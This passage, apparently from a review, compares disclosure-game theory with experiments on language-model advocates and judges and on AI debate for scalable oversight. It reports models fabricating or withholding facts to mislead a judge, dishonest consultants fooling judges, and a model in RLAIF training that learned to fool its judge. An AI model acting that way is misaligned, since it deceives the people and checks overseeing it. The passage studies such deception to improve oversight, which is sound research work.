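The fixed rule for the first version is to accept only if the advocate claims a good hand and shows at least a 7. In the second version, the judge checks the card with the higher claimed value and accepts only if the card matches the claim, the card is at least a 7, and the claimed total is at least 11. Both are among the optimal rules that Glazer and Rubinstein derived for a judge who can commit. The rules came within one percentage point of the best possible response, even though the advocates hadn't been told about any rule and didn't always act in their own interest.

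Judges in this experiment saw both cards after every round but still fell short of the fixed rule. Burdea and colleagues found only mild signs of learning, mostly in the first few rounds. The feedback was therefore not enough to teach judges the rule, but a designer who knows it could tell them in one sentence.

### Language models on both sides

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduced a game called MixTalk, in which language models play both the advocate and the judge. The advocate knows a list of facts, and the judge has to estimate all of them. The judge can check half of the facts and has to take the advocate's word for the rest. The game has three settings: a job application, a medical insurance claim and a used-car listing.

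1. The advocate sees all the facts, either 12 or 24 of them, and writes a message. It pays a small cost for each fact it states, and it may leave facts out.
2. The judge reads the message and may pay to check some of the checkable claims. The limit is between two and four checks with 12 facts, and between three and eight with 24.
3. The judge estimates every fact, including those the advocate omitted. It loses points for errors and for the cost of its checks.
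4. The advocate gains if the judge overrates certain facts, but for other facts it gains from an accurate estimate. It pays a penalty if a conclusive check contradicts one of its claims.

Mahmud and colleagues tested five models released in 2025: GPT-5-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model played both advocate and judge against all five, including itself, with 90 games per pairing. The models had no special training for the game.

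Their terms differ from those of disclosure theory. They use "skepticism" to mean the judge's tendency to depart from what the advocate stated. Their closest measure to skeptical inference is "pessimism", which is how far below the prior average the judge sets the facts that the advocate left out. All the measures in the table give more weight to facts that matter more for the score.

| Model | Omission, 12 facts | Omission, 24 facts | Fabrication, 12 facts | Skepticism as judge, 12 facts | Pessimism as judge, 12 facts |
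| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

In games with 24 facts, every model left out at least half of the facts by weight. Yet pessimism in those games was within 0.02 of zero for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, these three judges valued omitted facts at about what they would have expected before reading the message, much as an averaging judge would.

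This wasn't necessarily a mistake. Stating a fact lowers the advocate's payoff, and the advocate wants the judge to overrate only some of the facts, so it may leave others out for innocent reasons. Mahmud and colleagues don't report how pessimistic a perfectly rational judge would have been, so we can't calculate what share of the right correction their judges made, as we can from Sheth's numbers.

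In a more informative comparison, Mahmud and colleagues used Grok as the advocate and GPT-5-mini as the judge, and varied how far the judge could trust the evidence. Grok lied and exaggerated much more when the judge could check nothing and Grok could state facts without penalty. When the judge automatically saw the true value of every fact Grok disclosed, Grok almost stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable facts instead. This variant is close to a pure disclosure game, and Grok behaved as the theory predicts.

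In the disclosure game, the judge, GPT-5-mini, estimated the facts most accurately but was least pessimistic about what the advocate, Grok, had omitted. In theory, silence deserves the most suspicion in that game, because evidence is easy to show and impossible to fake. GPT-5-mini became more suspicious as Grok's claims became less reliable, which suggests that it distrusted the advocate in general rather than inferring why particular facts were missing. This comparison involved only one pair of models, and the change in the cost of stating facts may also have affected how GPT-5-mini read the omissions.

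Some evidence suggests that silence hurt advocates. Gemini omitted the most and had the lowest average score as an advocate in the games with 12 facts. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to the greater suspicion its messages provoked. However, a model that graded how convincing the messages were gave Gemini's about 1 out of 5 and the other models' almost 4, so poor arguments may explain the low score as much as missing facts do.

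Models that did well as advocates tended to do badly as judges, and vice versa. Kimi was one of the best advocates but the second-worst judge, while Gemini was among the best judges and the worst advocates. GPT-4.1-mini scored by far the worst as a judge. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as the other models', but it lost points by spending two to four times as much as they did on checks in the games with 12 facts.

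Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok's judging with advice drawn from earlier games. For each game, they found the judge that had scored highest against the same advocate. They calculated how often these best judges checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They added these figures to Grok's instructions, along with a spending limit 25 percent above the best judges' average, and had Grok judge the advocates' original messages again.

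| Change in Grok's results as judge | 12 facts | 24 facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Gap to the best judge seen, against the hardest advocate | −5.1% | −23.6% |
| Savings on checks | 3.1% | 18.7% |

Most of the improvement came from spending less on checks, with no loss of accuracy. The advice told Grok which claims to check and when to stop, but not what to infer from facts the advocate had left out. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether instructions can make a language model better at drawing conclusions from omissions.

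## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks the evidence

MixTalk gave the judge a single advocate. Experiments on AI debate add an opponent, and several hide the evidence from the judge, as a disclosure game does. They usually report how often the judge picks the right answer. Debate can raise that figure by bringing out more evidence or by letting one debater refute the other's false claim. It can also look good only because researchers compare it with a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

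### A digit seen through six pixels

*AI safety via debate* (2018) reported the first experiment of this kind. Two AI agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, did not. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits and then took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fit those pixels better.

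A pixel is verifiable evidence because the game shows the judge its true brightness. An agent can choose which pixel to reveal but can't change its brightness.

The researchers had trained the classifier on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. It therefore treated the pixels the agents chose as if they were random too, much as an averaging judge would.

| How the judge saw the pixels | Accuracy with six pixels | Accuracy with four pixels |
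| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate in which any wrong guess is a win for the liar | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate in which the liar must name its digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

In the last row, the liar tried all nine false digits on each image and won if any worked. This makes random pixels a fair baseline, because for a fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats the other nine exactly when it is the classifier's first choice.

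The agents exchanged no arguments, so the gain came from the choice of pixels. The honest agent chose only half of them, but these usually outweighed the liar's half. Naming the digit first made a large difference, as it does under Lipman and Seppi's rule, because the honest agent then had a definite claim to refute.

The agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, not blank ones. This restriction is a case of partial provability, and it helped the liar. Successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. An honest agent could have disproved many of these lies if it had been allowed to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

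*AI safety via debate* also describes a game for people in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one debater claims that a pixel is green, the other can win by revealing that it isn't, so leaving it hidden amounts to admitting the claim. The researchers tried this game only informally, but found it extremely hard to lie successfully.

### Stories the judge can't read

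Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science fiction stories instead of images. The 19 participants, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a story about 28,000 characters long and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only what the debaters wrote. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant got twice as much space and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

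Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Without help they would have been right about half the time, since they nearly always started close to even odds.

Debate did better than consultancy even though the judge saw less of the story, an average of 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote a lot because judges can't take their word for anything. A debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation.

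But an opponent can also show the judge the one passage that matters. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of unrefuted claims, and both probably contributed.

The result also depended on how well the consultants lied. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. When GPT-4 served as both debater and consultant, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

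In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on similar questions. GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument in their main experiment, and a second model picked the most persuasive. A program compared every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

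| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Human judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested (at least 89% expected) |

Most of the language-model judge's gain in accuracy seems to have come from disclosure. The judge became more accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, and less accurate when they removed the quotations and left the arguments. Language-model judges did best after one or two rounds. Because the debaters wrote each round at the same time, neither could reply to the other in a one-round debate.

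Human judges also said they relied on the evidence. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81 percent said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

In 74 percent of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding some or none exists. The same problem arises in Dye's model, but here the judge also has no idea how likely such evidence is to exist.

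An opponent solves this problem only if it finds the evidence. In 67 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often even though the story contained a decisive one. Disclosure theory assumes that advocates know which evidence is best for them, and these debaters often didn't. In 26 percent of the misjudged debates, the right answer was hard to support with quotations.

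Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, so this result may also reflect better disclosure. The researchers caution that the result depends on verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell.

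### When the judge lacks skill instead of evidence

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. They used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

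Debate beat consultancy on all nine. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was much less favorable.

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, text questions with nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it directly. This suggests that debate helped mainly by passing on part of the hidden text. Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden, it outperformed GPT-4 working alone on only one of ten tests.

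Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. On questions with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88 percent of the time. A judge who always believed it would be right just as often, compared with 50 percent of the time when the researchers assigned the answers. This time, consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than debate on these questions. Much of debate's earlier lead therefore came from making the consultant defend wrong answers.

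Debate still had an advantage that matters for oversight. Judges believed a consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debates, they caught wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

A judge with too little skill may choose the wrong answer even when a debater has refuted it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Disclosure theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a judge who sees a refutation understands it.

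People may benefit more from debate than language models do when nothing is hidden from the judge. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterward. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The debaters had no private documents to quote, so the gain must have come from their arguments. The gain was modest, since guessing would be right half the time and the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Among the language models that judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

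### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without hidden evidence or forced lying. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, then says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy uses the same setup without the critic.

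The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct solutions and incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself instead of summarizing what others said.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
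| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

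With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, but it remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Neither condition held in either pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

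The gains here came from refutation, and most of the improvement was judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, or an example that contradicts the proposed rule for a puzzle, and the judge can check that one case. Removing the later rounds left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that benefited, so one objection was usually enough. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the coding problems, so the gain didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

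### Training the debaters

The experiments described so far did not train their language models to win debates, though the original proposal depends on such training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models to play a version of the prover-estimator protocol. It used the same collection of story questions as the hidden-passage experiments but gave the estimator the story, so the prover had no private evidence to disclose.

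The prover again split its claim into subclaims for the estimator to rate, but a stronger language model, not a human, judged the last subclaim. The researchers trained the estimator to make its probabilities match these verdicts, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its probabilities didn't become reliably better. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble.

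Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and learning, since training may not find honest play even if it is the best strategy in theory. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, yet they also list small models, short debates and noisy rewards as likely causes, and they didn't test for obfuscated arguments. Their system also differed from the one in the theorem. The estimator was the same size as the prover, although the proof requires it to have more computing power, and it was rewarded for accurate probabilities rather than given the opposite of the prover's payoff. The prover barely changed during training, so the results tell us little about what a well-trained prover would do.

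Stronger models did learn from a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model solved mathematics problems and a critic tried to convince a weaker judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the training reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, but fell during training without it because the model learned to fool the judge. Nothing was hidden from the judge, so this gain came from criticism too. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge favored.

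### What a direct test would vary

The experiments with hidden stories come closest to a disclosure game, but both debaters had read the whole story, and the only drawback of quoting it was the space it took up. Researchers could test a disclosure game more directly by dividing a text into numbered passages and having a program decide which passages each debater receives. They would measure success by comparing the judge's decision with the one the same judge makes after reading every passage that either debater held. If they compared it only with the correct answer, they could not tell whether a mistake came from missing evidence or poor reasoning.

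The judge's accuracy should depend heavily on the share of the evidence each debater holds. If both debaters have every passage, each can show whatever the other leaves out. If each debater has an independent 50 percent chance of receiving any given passage, even perfect debaters would hide a third of the passages that at least one of them holds, as in the earlier example with separately delivered grades. If a judge did as well under this split as with fully informed debaters, something other than disclosure would have to be helping.

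Researchers could also deduct a fixed amount from a debater's reward for each passage it shows. Kartik and colleagues' model predicts that each debater will then show less when it has an opponent than when it argues alone, and that the judge may be worse off with two debaters than with one. Word limits already create a rough penalty, because quoting one passage leaves less room for another, but researchers can't set its size. To match the model, researchers would also need to reward debaters in proportion to the probability the judge gives their answer. Michael and colleagues instead used the logarithm of that probability, which punishes a debater heavily when the judge becomes nearly certain that it is wrong.

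Third, experiments could vary what the judge knows about withholding. One group of judges could receive only the transcript, another could also be told how many passages each debater held, and a third could get both, along with an instruction to assume that the missing passages hurt the side that withheld them. If the number alone improved decisions, judges would be drawing that inference themselves. If only the instruction helped, judges given just the number would have the information they needed but not know how to use it.

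Each version should also have a consultant who chooses its own answer, and a debate in which the judge sees only the quoted passages. The consultant would show how much the opponent adds when nobody has to defend an assigned answer. The quotation-only debate would show how much the judge gains from the evidence without the arguments.
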